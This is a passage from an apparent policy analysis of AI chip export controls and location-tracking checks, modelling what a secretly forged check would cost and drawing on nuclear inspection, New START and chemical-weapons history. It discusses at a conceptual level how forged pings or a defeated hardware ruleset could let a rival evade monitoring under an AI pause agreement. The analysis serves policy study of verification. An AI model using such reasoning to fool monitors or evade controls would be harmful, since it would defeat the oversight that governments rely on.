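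The December defence package combines tracking with a ban in the same way. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who backs all three bills, summed them up as sending China no chips or chipmaking equipment and tagging every chip that leaves the country. The House committee had advanced an earlier version of the Overwatch Act by 42 to 2 in January 2026, the same month as the looser BIS rule. According to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, that version would have given Congress 30 days to block certain export licences. Later versions ban sales of the most advanced chips outright.

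Export controls have recently loosened without a check, and tracking arrived alongside tighter rules. That doesn't show that checks don't cause loosening, because the same scandal drove both the tracking and the bans. US intelligence suspected a former Megaspeed executive, a woman close to Huang, of spying for China. To know what the tracking did, we would have to know what Congress would have passed without it, perhaps a cap on sales to Malaysia or Thailand. A government that never adopts a restriction because it trusts a check is relying on that check just as much as one that repeals a restriction, but there is no repealed rule to point to.

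The industry's behaviour is some evidence against a large effect. If chip companies had expected tracking to bring much looser controls, they would probably have welcomed it. But their trade association opposed the requirements in March 2026, and according to the press item on Banks' website, there was significant opposition in the technology industry to all three bills. However, companies can change their position once a law obliges them to pay for tracking anyway. Huang has long argued that American firms need to compete in China, and a year of clean location reports would help him make that case.

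BIS cannot approve a Blackwell for China while a ban set by law is in force, however many clean reports it receives, so the length of the ban matters. Eastland says it would last at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe an updated version of the bill that would make it permanent. If the package keeps the June timetable and the President signs it at the end of December 2026, tracking would become compulsory by about the end of 2027 and an 18-month ban could lapse in mid-2028. Congress would then have about half a year of reports when deciding whether to renew the ban. The estimate of what it costs to break the check would not arrive for about another six months.

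### What a secretly broken check would cost in chips

Suppose, as an invented example, that strict rules allow 100,000 chips a year into a country with a smuggling problem, and that smugglers divert 10% of them. The US government then requires a check on the chips and, because it trusts the check's reports, allows 400,000 a year.

| | Chips allowed | Share diverted | Chips diverted | Chips reaching approved users |
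|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rules, no check | 100,000 | 10% | 10,000 | 90,000 |
| Looser rules, working check | 400,000 | 2% | 8,000 | 392,000 |
| Looser rules, secretly broken check | 400,000 | 10% | 40,000 | 360,000 |
| Looser rules, secretly broken check, and easier approval draws in smugglers | 400,000 | 20% | 80,000 | 320,000 |

If the check works, the country gets four times as many chips and smugglers get slightly fewer. If the check is secretly broken, smugglers get 30,000 more chips a year than under strict rules, or 70,000 more in the worse case.

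Even a working check can justify only a limited loosening of export controls. If a check cuts diversion from 10% to 2%, exports can rise fivefold, from 100,000 chips to 500,000, before smugglers get more chips than they did without it. If it cut diversion only to 5%, the limit would be 200,000, and allowing 400,000 would double the number of diverted chips even if nobody had broken the check. A government that sets its quota from the check's advertised performance will allow too many chips if the real performance is lower.

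Epoch estimates that smugglers moved about 280,000 chips into China in 2025. An extra 30,000 would increase that flow by about 11%, and an extra 70,000 by 25%. These figures are for one country, so if Washington loosened its rules for four such countries, an extra 70,000 for each would double the flow.

The effect on China's total computing power is smaller. Epoch's median estimate for smuggled chips, 660,000 H100-equivalents, is about a third of that total, so the total at the end of 2025 was roughly 2 million. If diverted chips were worth about 1.4 H100s each, the average for smuggled chips, one year of a secretly broken check would add about 2% to the total, or 5% in the worse case. If they were all the newest kind, worth perhaps 2.5 H100s each, it would add about 4% or 9%. These percentages would shrink by the time any mandatory check is running, because China will have more computing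 power by then. Epoch's wide range for smuggling also makes the total uncertain, but not by enough to raise the 5% above about 6%.

Infobae reports that Nvidia took a similar view of present smuggling, telling MIT Technology Review that the known diversion was tiny compared with the capacity China already had. The loss is more serious than the percentages suggest, because the diverted chips could end up in one place and are better than what China can make. A single cluster of 70,000 chips would approach the 100,000 or more that leading developers use. FDD Action quotes Chris McGuire, a former US official, as saying that the best American chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's best. By that measure, 30,000 of the newest American chips would match 150,000 of Huawei's best.

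The loss also grows with time. If a secret break lasted 6.9 years, the average for the software flaws in the RAND study, smugglers would get about 207,000 extra chips, or 483,000 in the worse case. By comparison, Epoch's median estimate of the physical chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 is 466,000. Hundreds of thousands of missing chips would probably attract attention before 6.9 years had passed, and the first ones smuggled would be obsolete by the end.

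Commerce approved 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers in 2026, more than ten times the extra loss in the worse year of this example. If the buyers had taken delivery, that one decision would have given them more chips than a decade of extra losses from the broken check.

### When the exchange is worth the risk

Counting only diverted chips leaves out the reason for selling more. Let each chip that reaches an approved user be worth 1 to the government, in revenue and influence, and let each diverted chip cost it *k*. The strict rules are then worth 90,000 − 10,000*k*. Looser rules with a secretly broken check are worth 360,000 − 40,000*k*, and are better than the strict rules only if

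$$270{,}000 > 30{,}000\,k, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad k < 9$$

A government with *k* below 9 would have loosened its rules without a check, so a secretly broken check leaves it no worse off than having none. If Washington keeps strict rules and expects 10% of chips to be diverted, it is behaving as though *k* is above 9, meaning that a diverted chip does more than nine times as much harm as a legitimate sale does good. For such a government, the table gives the highest chance of a secret break at which loosening the rules in exchange for a check is still worthwhile.

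| Harm from one diverted chip, compared with the gain from one legitimate sale | Break-even chance if a broken check leaves diversion at 10% | Break-even chance if diversion rises to 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 91% | 41% |
| 20 times | 51% | 23% |
| 50 times | 25% | 11% |
| 100 times | 16% | 7% |
| Only diversion counts | 6% | 3% |

An official who worries moderately about smuggling could accept looser controls in exchange for a fairly insecure check, because the extra sales are valuable and most chips still go where they should. An official who cares only about keeping chips out of China should refuse that trade unless a secret break is very unlikely, because looser controls offset nearly all of a working check's benefit. People who disagree about the trade may therefore agree about how secure the chips are but disagree about *k*.

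Washington can also require the check without changing the quota. With 100,000 chips still allowed, a working check would cut diversion from 10,000 to 2,000, while a secretly broken one would leave it at 10,000. If a check cut all smuggling by the same four-fifths, it would stop up to 224,000 chips a year at Epoch's 2025 smuggling rate, though smugglers would adapt and older chips would have no check. With the quota unchanged, a secret break would do little harm beyond wasting the money spent on the system, provided that officials had not cut the inspections and intelligence work that catch smugglers now.

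## Whether inspections and intelligence collection are cut back

A government that trusts a check may also spend less on inspections and intelligence. Since these could expose a secret break, cutting them lets the break go undetected for longer.

CNAS expects physical inspections to become "less necessary" at the last stage of its plan, full tamper-proofing, though it would keep some "where required". The plan therefore calls for the fewest inspections when designers are most confident in the chip, and if the designers were wrong, hardly anyone would be opening chips to find out.

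Cost could also lead to fewer inspections. A budget official could reasonably take the Georgetown simulations as a reason to pay for pings instead of inspections. But the simulations compare chips found per dollar, which leaves out the value of inspections once someone has learned to forge the pings. BIS has so few officials abroad that cutting them could not save much, so Congress is more likely to refuse the extra officials BIS has asked for, on the grounds that tracked chips don't need them.

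### What a cut would cost

Suppose, for illustration, that inspections have a 30% chance of catching a given violation in any year, intelligence has a 40% chance, and the two work independently. The violation escapes both with probability 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, so the government has a 58% chance of catching it each year. Catching it takes 1/0.58, or about 1.7 years, on average.

The government then adds a check that catches 90% of violations a year. Because it trusts the check, it halves its effort on the other two sources, and their chances fall to 15% and 20%. If the check works, the yearly chance of detection is

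$$1-(0.85\times 0.80\times 0.10)\approx 93\%$$

If a rival has secretly broken the check, the last factor drops out:

$$1-(0.85\times 0.80)=32\%$$

Detection then takes about 3.1 years on average, nearly twice as long as with no check. The chance that the violation is still hidden after five years rises from about 1% to about 15%.

The harm depends entirely on how much the government cuts:

| Share of inspections and intelligence kept | Yearly detection, working check | Yearly detection, secretly broken check | Average time to detection, secretly broken check |
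|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 96% | 58% | 1.7 years |
| 75% | 95% | 46% | 2.2 years |
| 50% | 93% | 32% | 3.1 years |
| 25% | 92% | 17% | 6.0 years |
| None | 90% | 0% | Never |

In the top row, detection with a secretly broken check is the same as with no check. The working column barely changes from top to bottom, which makes cuts tempting. An official who trusts the check will think that halving the other sources lowers detection by 2.6 percentage points, from 95.8% to 93.2%. If the check is secretly broken, the real loss is 26 points. The official underestimates the loss tenfold by assuming that the other sources matter only for the 10% of violations the check misses. If the official believed the check caught 99%, the same cut would appear to lower detection by about a quarter of a point, and the real loss would still be 26.

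With the other sources halved, the government still detects violations sooner on average with the check than without one, as long as fewer than about 32% of violators have secretly broken it. The share among violators could be much higher than the chance that a randomly chosen check is broken. A working check deters or catches those who can't defeat it, so the remaining violators will tend to be those who can.

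### Inspections in trusted nuclear states

No government has relied on AI chip checks for long enough to show how far it would cut inspections and intelligence collection. The closest measured case is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear plants to confirm that states are not diverting material to weapons. Since 2001, it has reduced routine inspections in some states in return for better assurance of other kinds.

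Under an ordinary agreement, the agency concludes only that all the material a state has declared is accounted for. The discovery of undeclared nuclear work in Iraq and North Korea in the early 1990s showed how much such a conclusion can leave out. In response, the agency's board approved the Additional Protocol in 1997. A state that signs it reports on more of its nuclear activities, including research and uranium mining, and opens more places to inspectors. After extra scrutiny, typically lasting several years, the agency may reach a "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the state remains in peaceful use. It can then apply *integrated safeguards*, a lighter combination of inspections and other measures. By 2022 it was doing so in 69 of the 70 states for which it had reached that conclusion.

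The IAEA counts its work in inspection days, each being up to eight hours of access to a facility for one inspector. For spent fuel at nuclear power plants, integrated safeguards can lengthen the agency's target time for detecting diversion from three months to a year, so inspectors come less often. In 2004 Xerri and Nackaerts, two safeguards specialists, put the total saving from integrated safeguards at around 5% of inspection days, and around 20% at reactors and plants that make low-enriched fuel. A later estimate was a saving of several hundred days at the most common type of reactor. The agency reported nearly 14,000 days in the field in 2018, a slightly broader measure than inspection days, and 5% of that is about 700 days.

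If the agency's experience is a guide, the upper rows of the table are the realistic ones. Cutting inspections by 20% and leaving intelligence alone would lower yearly detection in the example from 58% to about 54%, and the average wait would grow from 1.7 years to about 1.8. Even going from four visits a year to one, as with spent fuel, would lower detection only to about 45%, with an average wait of 2.2 years. (This assumes that the chance of detection falls in proportion to the number of visits.)

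The agency's total inspection days rose unevenly between 1980 and 2022, while the number of inspections levelled off in the mid-2000s. In a regression on those years, controlling for the amount of nuclear material and the number of facilities, each additional state under integrated safeguards is associated with about 176 fewer inspection days a year. Each additional state that has an Additional Protocol is associated with a similar number of extra days.

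The estimate of 176 days per state is hard to take literally. Across 69 states, it comes to about 12,000 days, nearly as many as inspectors spent in the field in 2018, and many of those states have little nuclear material to inspect. Most of the variables also rose together over the period, so their effects are hard to separate. But the direction of the effect is believable, since the agency did less in states it trusted and used the time elsewhere.

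The International Atomic Energy Agency had plenty of other uses for its inspectors' time. Its largest funders have pressed since 1985 for a budget that grows no faster than inflation, while the amount of nuclear material it monitors grew by nearly a quarter between 2010 and 2018. When it took on monitoring the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, it set up an office of more than 250 people. Most of them came from its other safeguards work, and it did not permanently replace them there.

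The agency also kept several precautions. It reviews its broader conclusion every year, so a state can lose the lighter treatment. Inspectors keep the wider access that the Additional Protocol gives them, and they still verify spent fuel, though less often. An export control agency could similarly build confidence through a few years of heavier inspection before reducing visits.

The comparison with chips is imperfect because integrated safeguards depend on the agency's judgement about a state, which a laboratory can't forge by copying a key. The agency's remote monitoring is more like a location ping. The agency leaves cameras, seals and radiation detectors in nuclear plants, and since 1998 some of these devices have sent their data directly to headquarters. By 2022 it was receiving more than 1,790 data streams from 32 states.

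The agency introduced remote monitoring partly to reduce visits, and it estimated that this saved about 277 inspection days in 2010. In the regression, however, each additional data stream is associated with about 2.5 more inspection days. Across 1,790 streams that would be nearly 4,500 days, far too many for cameras to have caused. More likely, data streams and inspections both grew with the workload. Inspectors may also have spent the days they saved on other field work. Either way, there is no sign in these figures that remote monitoring led to deep cuts in inspection.

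Remote monitoring can also cover material that inspectors have trouble reaching, a benefit the detection example leaves out. In 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic, the agency's inspectors spent an extra 2,136 days in quarantine, equal to over 14% of its field days that year, while remote systems continued to monitor the material. A check on chips would do the same job in a country that refuses end-use checks, where there would be no visits to cut.

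### Satellites and the New START treaty

Intelligence is harder to study because agencies don't publish how they use it. The best public evidence comes from New START, the treaty that limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads each. It took effect in 2011 and expired on 5 February 2026. Arguments over the treaty were often about *national technical means*, the satellites, sensors and other remote collection that a state uses without the other side's help.

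Treaty reports and satellites did somewhat different jobs. *The Importance of the New START Treaty* (Vaddi, 2019), testimony to a House committee, explains how the reports worked. Twice a year the United States and Russia exchanged data on their missiles, bombers and bases. Each weapon had its own identification number, and a side that moved one to another base had to notify the other within five days. By late 2019 the two had exchanged more than 19,000 notifications. American inspectors could make 18 visits a year, giving Russia 32 hours' notice and naming the site only after they had arrived in the country. At a missile base they could pick any missile and count its warheads. Satellites are poorly placed to count warheads but are better at finding silos and following large weapons.

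While the Senate was considering the treaty in 2010, officials said it would let them collect less intelligence on Russia by other means. General Kevin P. Chilton was then head of US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces. In *Statement of General Kevin P. Chilton* (Chilton, 2010), he said that without the treaty, the United States would have to focus more of its "low density/high demand intelligence collection and analysis assets" on Russian nuclear forces. These are assets that are few in number and that many commanders want.

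According to the Washington Times (2010), intelligence agencies were telling Congress that without a treaty they would need to point more satellites at Russia, including some they could otherwise use to support troops in Iraq and Afghanistan. One intelligence official told the newspaper that inspections would "allow us to focus our resources on other targets right now".

The argument came up again in 2019, over whether to extend the treaty. Vaddi said the treaty let intelligence agencies concentrate on priority targets such as the missile programmes of Iran, China and North Korea. He quoted Admiral Charles Richard, the incoming head of Strategic Command, who expected that without the treaty the agencies would have to adjust their "collection priorities and capability investments". Vaddi doubted that they could fully replace the information they got from inspections, even with more money.

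The saving that supporters described is also the reliance effect. If inspections free satellites to watch Iran, then Russia would have faced fewer satellites even if it had secretly defeated the inspections. None of these officials suggested that Russia could do so, and inspectors who choose a missile on arrival are much harder to fool than a remote server checking a signature. But a government relying on a chip check that was easier to forge would have the same reason to move scarce satellites elsewhere.

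The testimony has two weaknesses. The officials wanted the Senate to approve the treaty or the President to extend it, so they had reason to stress the harm from losing it. They also predicted what agencies would do without giving public figures for satellites or analysts. *The Washington Times* also quoted doubters, including John Noonan, a former missile-launch officer with experience of treaty inspections, who refused to believe that agencies had moved everything that watched Russia through the Cold War to other targets.

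Paula DeSutter, who had run the State Department's verification bureau from 2002 to 2009, agreed that satellite coverage of Russian strategic forces was declining. She blamed the spread of weapons to other countries, terrorism, the wars American troops were fighting, and a decline in overall satellite capability. An earlier treaty with on-site inspections was in force throughout her time in office, so the decline happened while the United States had a check. But by her account the check did not cause it, and much of the decline therefore belongs in the baseline.

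### After the inspections stopped

The end of New START offers a partial test. If inspections had let intelligence agencies monitor Russia less closely, the agencies should have had trouble tracking its nuclear forces once inspections stopped. Inspections ended in 2020 because of the pandemic and never restarted, and in February 2023 Russia stopped carrying out the treaty altogether.

Two days before the treaty expired, its chief American negotiator told a Senate committee that Russia had stayed within the limits on warheads and launchers despite its violation (Gottemoeller 2026, *Testimony of Rose Gottemoeller*). She said the United States had confirmed this through national technical means. By her account, sources other than inspections were still good enough to verify the main limits nearly six years after the last inspection. This is evidence against deep cuts to intelligence collection,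 but it is not conclusive, because agencies could have moved satellites away from Russia and then back during those years.

Former officials expect intelligence estimates to become gradually less precise. In *Nukes Without Limits?*, from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), Michael Elliott, who represented the Joint Chiefs of Staff in the treaty negotiations, said that estimates would widen from a narrow figure to a range of possibilities. He expected commanders to become more cautious and ask for more weapons. Neither he nor Gottemoeller said whether agencies had reassigned satellites or analysts to Russia.

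In 2026 US Strategic Command published an estimate of the whole Russian arsenal, the government's first such disclosure in more than three decades, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026). It estimated about 4,600 warheads, with 2,600 for strategic weapons and up to 2,000 for shorter-range ones. The estimate shows that American agencies were still collecting intelligence, but it provides little evidence about the effect of losing inspections, because New START never covered the shorter-range warheads and its inspectors had never counted them.

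The strongest evidence against large cuts is how the United States and Russia monitored each other while the treaty was working. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, they relied on national technical means for most of the information they needed and used inspections and data exchanges to confirm it. A country that gets most of its information from satellites would notice the loss if it pointed many of them elsewhere.

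As a condition of approving the treaty, the Senate also required the President to certify every year that national technical means were sufficient to monitor Russian compliance and give timely warning of a breakout (Congressional Record, 2010). After the first year, each certification had to come with a report. This kind of hedge takes little effort, and Congress could require something similar of BIS.

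Its wording left a gap, though, because the President had to certify that national technical means were sufficient "in conjunction with" the treaty's own verification. Satellite monitoring could therefore decline as long as inspections made up the difference, which would be harmful if the inspections had secretly failed. In the detection example, the 93% figure would meet this requirement, and the 32% figure would never appear in the report. A certificate designed to guard against a secret break would have to state what the government could detect if the check's reports were worthless.

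### When a check helps intelligence

In the example so far, the check and the other sources compete for money, but they can also support each other. Under New START, analysts learned from notifications which missile should be at which base, and could then compare the claim with a photograph. In 2010 Gottemoeller described inspections and satellite imagery as ways of checking the notifications.

The treaty also barred each side from interfering with the other's satellites. CFR notes that this protection ended with the treaty and that analysts might now mistake a blinded satellite for the start of an attack. *Inspections Without Inspectors*, published by the Federation of American Scientists in November 2025, proposes an interim agreement in which each side would expose its weapons for the other's satellites to count. The agreement would keep the data exchanges but not the on-site visits. SALT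 II, a Cold War arms agreement, also relied largely on satellites.

Chip reports could help analysts in the same way. Suppose a company's pings place 20,000 AI chips in a warehouse in Malaysia. With cooling and other equipment, chips of the H100's generation would need around 25 to 30 megawatts. An analyst could check photographs of the warehouse for a power connection and cooling equipment of that size. If the building had neither, the pings would be false, and the government would know that somebody had broken the check. The pings give analysts a claim to test, but this helps only if somebody still has time to look at the photographs.

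Agencies can lose that time for reasons unrelated to a check. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* reports funding cuts at the State Department, the National Nuclear Security Administration's nonproliferation office, and the office that oversees the intelligence agencies. It says the cuts have reduced the capacity to carry out a successor to New START. If American monitoring of chips shrank after tracking became compulsory, some of the decline might have happened anyway.

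### People who monitor reliable machines

A government can keep its inspectors and satellites and still rely too much on a check, because the people who read the inspection reports and satellite images may pay less attention to them. Psychologists have studied this in the laboratory, mostly with aviation in mind.

In 1993 Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh reported experiments in which 40 people used a simple flight simulator in four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges for faults. The system sometimes missed a fault, which the person was supposed to catch. Its reliability stayed either high or low throughout for some people and alternated between high and low every ten minutes for others.

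After about 20 minutes, people with the steady system caught about a third of its failures, while people whose system kept changing caught about four-fifths. People did very well with either system when watching the gauges was their only task. A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey found the same complacency in both experts and beginners when other tasks competed for their attention, and reported that simple practice did not cure it.

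Two of these findings apply to AI chips. Export control officers have many competing tasks because they cover every kind of controlled good. A secretly broken check also gives the same result every time, that all is well. A check that sometimes fails openly might keep its users more alert.

The detection rates should not go into the example above, though. The people in the experiment watched gauges for minutes, and they could have seen any fault they missed by looking at the screen. A forged ping looks genuine however closely an official studies it, so officials would have to notice other evidence, such as a photograph of a smuggled server. Agencies also employ people whose job is to distrust what others tell them, and they make decisions over months with several people involved. The experiments make it plausible that trust would dull officials' attention, but they don't show by how much.

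An agency could measure this itself by planting violations. It could move a few of its own chips to places that don't match their reported locations, leave the kind of traces a smuggler would, and see how long its analysts took to notice.

### Following the alarms

A check can lead officials to scrutinize a competent cheat less, even if budgets and attention don't fall, because they sensibly send inspectors where the check raises an alarm and a successful forgery never raises one.

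In another invented example, inspectors can make 100 visits a year to 1,000 sites. Smugglers have diverted chips from 45 of the sites, and an inspection always uncovers this. With no check, officials choose sites at random, so each has a 10% chance of a visit and inspectors find 4.5 of the 45 on average. Officials then add a check, which raises an alarm at 50 sites. Of these, 40 are real cases and 10 are faults or bad connections. At the other five diverted sites, smugglers have learned to forge the replies. Inspectors visit all 50 sites with alarms and spend their remaining 50 visits on the 950 sites without them.

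| | No check | Check, with inspectors following alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a visit to a site that raises an alarm | 10% | 100% |
| Chance of a visit to a forger's site | 10% | 5.3% |
| Expected number of ordinary smugglers found | 4 | 40 |
| Expected number of forgers found | 0.5 | 0.26 |

This is a large improvement for export control as a whole, and an agency that measured itself by cases found could rightly call it a success. But the forgers, who are the cheats most likely to have a state behind them, are about half as likely to get a visit as they were before the check existed. If officials spent every visit on alarms, they would never visit the forgers.

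The remedy is to set aside enough random visits to keep each quiet site's chance of inspection at 10%. That takes 95 visits, plus the 50 for alarms. On these numbers, a government that adopts a check would need 145 inspections a year instead of 100, or 45% more, to avoid losing ground against its most capable opponents. The extra overseas staff that BIS has requested would be more than enough if visits grew in proportion to staff.

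## Whether a state would pause or disarm while a rival cheats

The greatest risk a government could take in relying on a chip check is to pause its own AI development. If it stopped training stronger models because clean reports convinced it that a rival had stopped too, a secretly broken check would let the rival move ahead. No government has paused on this basis, but researchers have drafted agreements that would ask governments to do so.

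### What the proposed agreements would stake

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft agreement written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that warns that superintelligence could wipe out humanity. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that halts progress towards AI smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, potentially for decades.

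The draft would ban training runs that use more than about 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of computing. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. People could keep using existing models. The coalition would also restrict research that improves AI algorithms or endangers the checks, and would verify compliance through intelligence, interviews and whistleblowers.

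An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ useful operations a second in training, so 16 of them, the limit on chips, would need about two years to reach the training limit of 10²⁴ operations. But 10,000 hidden H100s would reach it in little more than a day, and would finish a run 100 times larger in about four months. A check on chips would have to reveal them within weeks to stop the larger run.

Scher and colleagues would start with inspectors who have continuing physical access to the chips. Meanwhile, the coalition would develop tamper-resistant mechanisms inside the chips, which would allow more kinds of safe use with fewer intrusive inspections. The agreement would therefore rely more on these mechanisms over time.

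Aarne and Petrie describe two kinds of agreement that depend more directly on the chips. In a *verification-based* agreement, the devices report what they have done, and the other states retaliate against any state that cheats. In a *ruleset-based* agreement, the devices block forbidden computations. Each set of rules expires, as an operating licence does, and a device without the next set locks itself down. The major powers would each have to sign new rules, so any of them could veto a change.

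The second design is more dangerous if one power has secretly defeated it, because the honest powers' chips are still bound by the rules. Aarne and Petrie point out that the cheat could then refuse to sign any more updates, which would shut down its rivals' chips while its own kept running. To prevent this, they suggest letting some fraction of the powers extend the old rules. But if one signature is enough, a power could agree to stricter rules in public and secretly extend the looser ones for some of its own data centres.

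### Where the talks stand

As of December 2026, no agreement between governments limits AI training. When Scher and colleagues published their draft, they conceded that the political will for such an agreement did not exist.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called for a slowdown in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reports that Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. No government verifies these companies' promises.

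Later that month, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China and a channel for discussing AI incidents, with the next exchange due by November (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Talking about incidents doesn't require either side to slow down. Days later, Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press.

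With no verified pause to study, the evidence on how states behave has to come from arms control.

### Whether agreements lull the states that sign them

*Lulling* is the idea that an agreement makes a state feel safer than it is, so it neglects its defences. Michael Krepon, co-founder of the Stimson Center think tank, collects examples of the charge in *Lulling and Stifling* (Arms Control Wonk, 2014). During the debate over the 1963 test ban, one witness warned the Senate about the "psychological atmosphere" the treaty had created. The Joint Chiefs' similar fear of euphoria led to four safeguards and, by Krepon's count, more than 700 underground tests. When Ronald Reagan was considering arms reductions in the 1980s, the writer Norman Podhoretz predicted that the democratic side would cut back while the totalitarian side built up, as he thought had happened with the naval treaties of the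 1920s and 1930s.

Henry Kissinger answered the charge in 1972, when the Nixon administration was trying to win Congress's support for the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) agreements. He said a country should not have to keep up tension with an enemy merely to justify programmes it needed for its survival anyway. Krepon calls the warnings "false alarms".

Arms control still has critics. Dodge (2026), in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, argues that the United States follows the letter and even the "spirit" of treaties, while its adversaries ignore them when they become inconvenient. Moscow greatly increased the number and lethality of its strategic warheads after the 1972 agreements, one of which restricted missile defences. After the Cold War, Washington stopped testing nuclear weapons and almost stopped modernising them, and no adversary did the same. Trachtenberg (2021), in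 *Overselling and Underperforming*, complains that the United States cut its arsenal under treaties but often failed to modernise what remained.

Both works come from the National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank that has long criticised arms control. Its best evidence is testimony from the Soviet general Nikolai Detinov, who, according to the National Institute for Public Policy (2021), said that the limits on missile defence freed resources for the next generation of missiles with multiple warheads.

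If Detinov was right, SALT I failed to produce the restraint its American supporters had promised, but the episode is poor evidence about what happens when a state trusts a check. The treaty capped missile launchers, not warheads, so the Soviet Union could add warheads without cheating. American satellites could see the new missiles. The United States was also fitting its own missiles with multiple warheads at the time, which suggests the treaty had not lulled it.

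*Superpower Arms Control*, edited by Carnesale and Haass (1987), tested common claims about arms control against its history. In one chapter, the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones reviewed the record on the lulling and stimulating effects of arms control. The *Foreign Affairs* reviewer asked whether the book's evidence showed that agreements lulled the United States into spending less on defence, and answered "quite the contrary". The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which had an interest in the answer, commissioned the book.

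The "stimulating" effect that Lynn-Jones writes about happened repeatedly. A president who wants a treaty needs the support of the armed forces and the Senate, and wins it by agreeing to new weapons. Melvin Laird, Nixon's defence secretary, tied his support for SALT I to money for a new missile submarine and a new bomber. Even Bunn (1990), who defends negotiated agreements in *Arms Control's Enduring Worth*, admits that negotiators often justify new weapons as bargaining chips.

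Where spending did fall, the agreement was not always the cause. Time's *The Detente Dilemma*, a first-person account from inside the Nixon administration, reports that Congress was already cutting the budget, which was opening a gap between American and Soviet forces, and that the Pentagon took up SALT in the hope that a ceiling would close it. Some of the American restraint that followed would therefore have happened without the agreement. Talks can also hold back weapons before there is a treaty. The Heritage Foundation's *The Limits of Arm Control* complained in the 1980s that Congress had linked its support for the MX missile to flexibility in negotiations, which in effect gave Moscow a veto.

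Officials have also erred towards suspicion. American Foreign Relations' *Arms Control and Disarmament* counts seven alleged Soviet violations in a White House report of 1984, 13 in 1985 and 18 in 1986. A 1988 review led by Gloria Duffy judged all but one of them inaccurate, ambiguous or no longer relevant. That review may have been too generous, since the White House reports correctly accused the Soviet Union of keeping an offensive biological weapons programme.

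An agreement can also do harm if a state sees the cheating and does nothing. Keith Payne, in his foreword to Dodge's study, says that Washington values keeping agreements alive so much that it is reluctant to call out violations or act on them, and keeps observing terms its opponents have abandoned. Bunn's argument that treaties make restraint hard to reverse is a reason to take this seriously, though he means it as praise. Of the reciprocal steps the superpowers took in 1963 and 1964, only the one in a ratified treaty still held in 1990. Reagan dropped the unratified SALT II agreement with modest political damage but could not undo the treaty on missile defences. An agreement that binds a state this firmly will also bind it while it argues at home about whether the evidence of cheating is good enough.

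These cases are good evidence that signing a treaty does not usually make the United States spend less on defence. They are much weaker evidence of what a state would do if it wrongly concluded that its rival was complying, because neither side in any of them had secretly defeated the other's main means of checking.

### Syria's undeclared weapons

Syria comes closer, because American officials spoke as though a verified agreement had removed weapons that were still there. In August 2013 Syrian government forces fired rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin into suburbs of Damascus, killing hundreds of people. President Barack Obama threatened air strikes, then dropped them in favour of a US deal with Russia in September. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents and ingredients. The last of the declared stock left the country in June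 2014.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, verified the removal and destruction of what Syria had declared. No one forged anything in that process. But some officials talked as if Syria had declared everything. In July 2014 Secretary of State John Kerry said the deal had got all the chemical weapons out. In January 2017 Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser, told an interviewer that Syria had verifiably given up its stockpile. Eleven weeks later a Syrian aircraft dropped sarin on the town of Khan Shaykhun and killed more than 80 people.

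Trust in the deal changed less than these statements suggest. OPCW specialists had been questioning gaps in Syria's declaration since 2014. In February 2016 James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, told Congress that Syria had not declared its whole programme. Within three days of the Khan Shaykhun attack, the United States had blamed the Syrian government and fired 59 cruise missiles at one of its air bases. American agencies had evidently kept watching. If confidence in the deal did harm, it probably did so by easing the pressure on Syria to explain the gaps, and that effect would be hard to measure.

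Obama also gave up the air strikes before inspectors had verified anything, so he was relying more on the bargain and the threat behind it than on any check. Without the deal, Syria would have kept both its undeclared sarin and the 1,300 tonnes, and limited strikes would not have destroyed most of that.

The extent of Syria's omissions from its chemical weapons declaration became clearer after President Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. Over the years, the OPCW had opened 26 questions about the declaration and settled only seven. In 2025 it estimated that more than 100 sites might have had some connection with chemical weapons, while Assad's government had acknowledged about two dozen. If that estimate is right, inspectors worked for more than a decade from a list that left out most of the relevant sites. Hidden data centres would pose the same problem for an agreement on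 AI.

### A treaty with no check to trust

By the critics' logic, a state with no check should stay alert. The Biological Weapons Convention is a test of that, because it has never had an inspection system. Daley attributes the lack of one partly to the fact that the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or weapons, and partly to disputes over commercial secrets, biodefence and export controls.

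The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969 and then destroyed its stocks. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, then expanded its weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. It hid much of the programme inside a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. American officials had suspicions by the mid-1970s. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the next year the United States accused the Soviet Union of violating the convention. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on tainted meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only in 1989, when one of its directors, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain.

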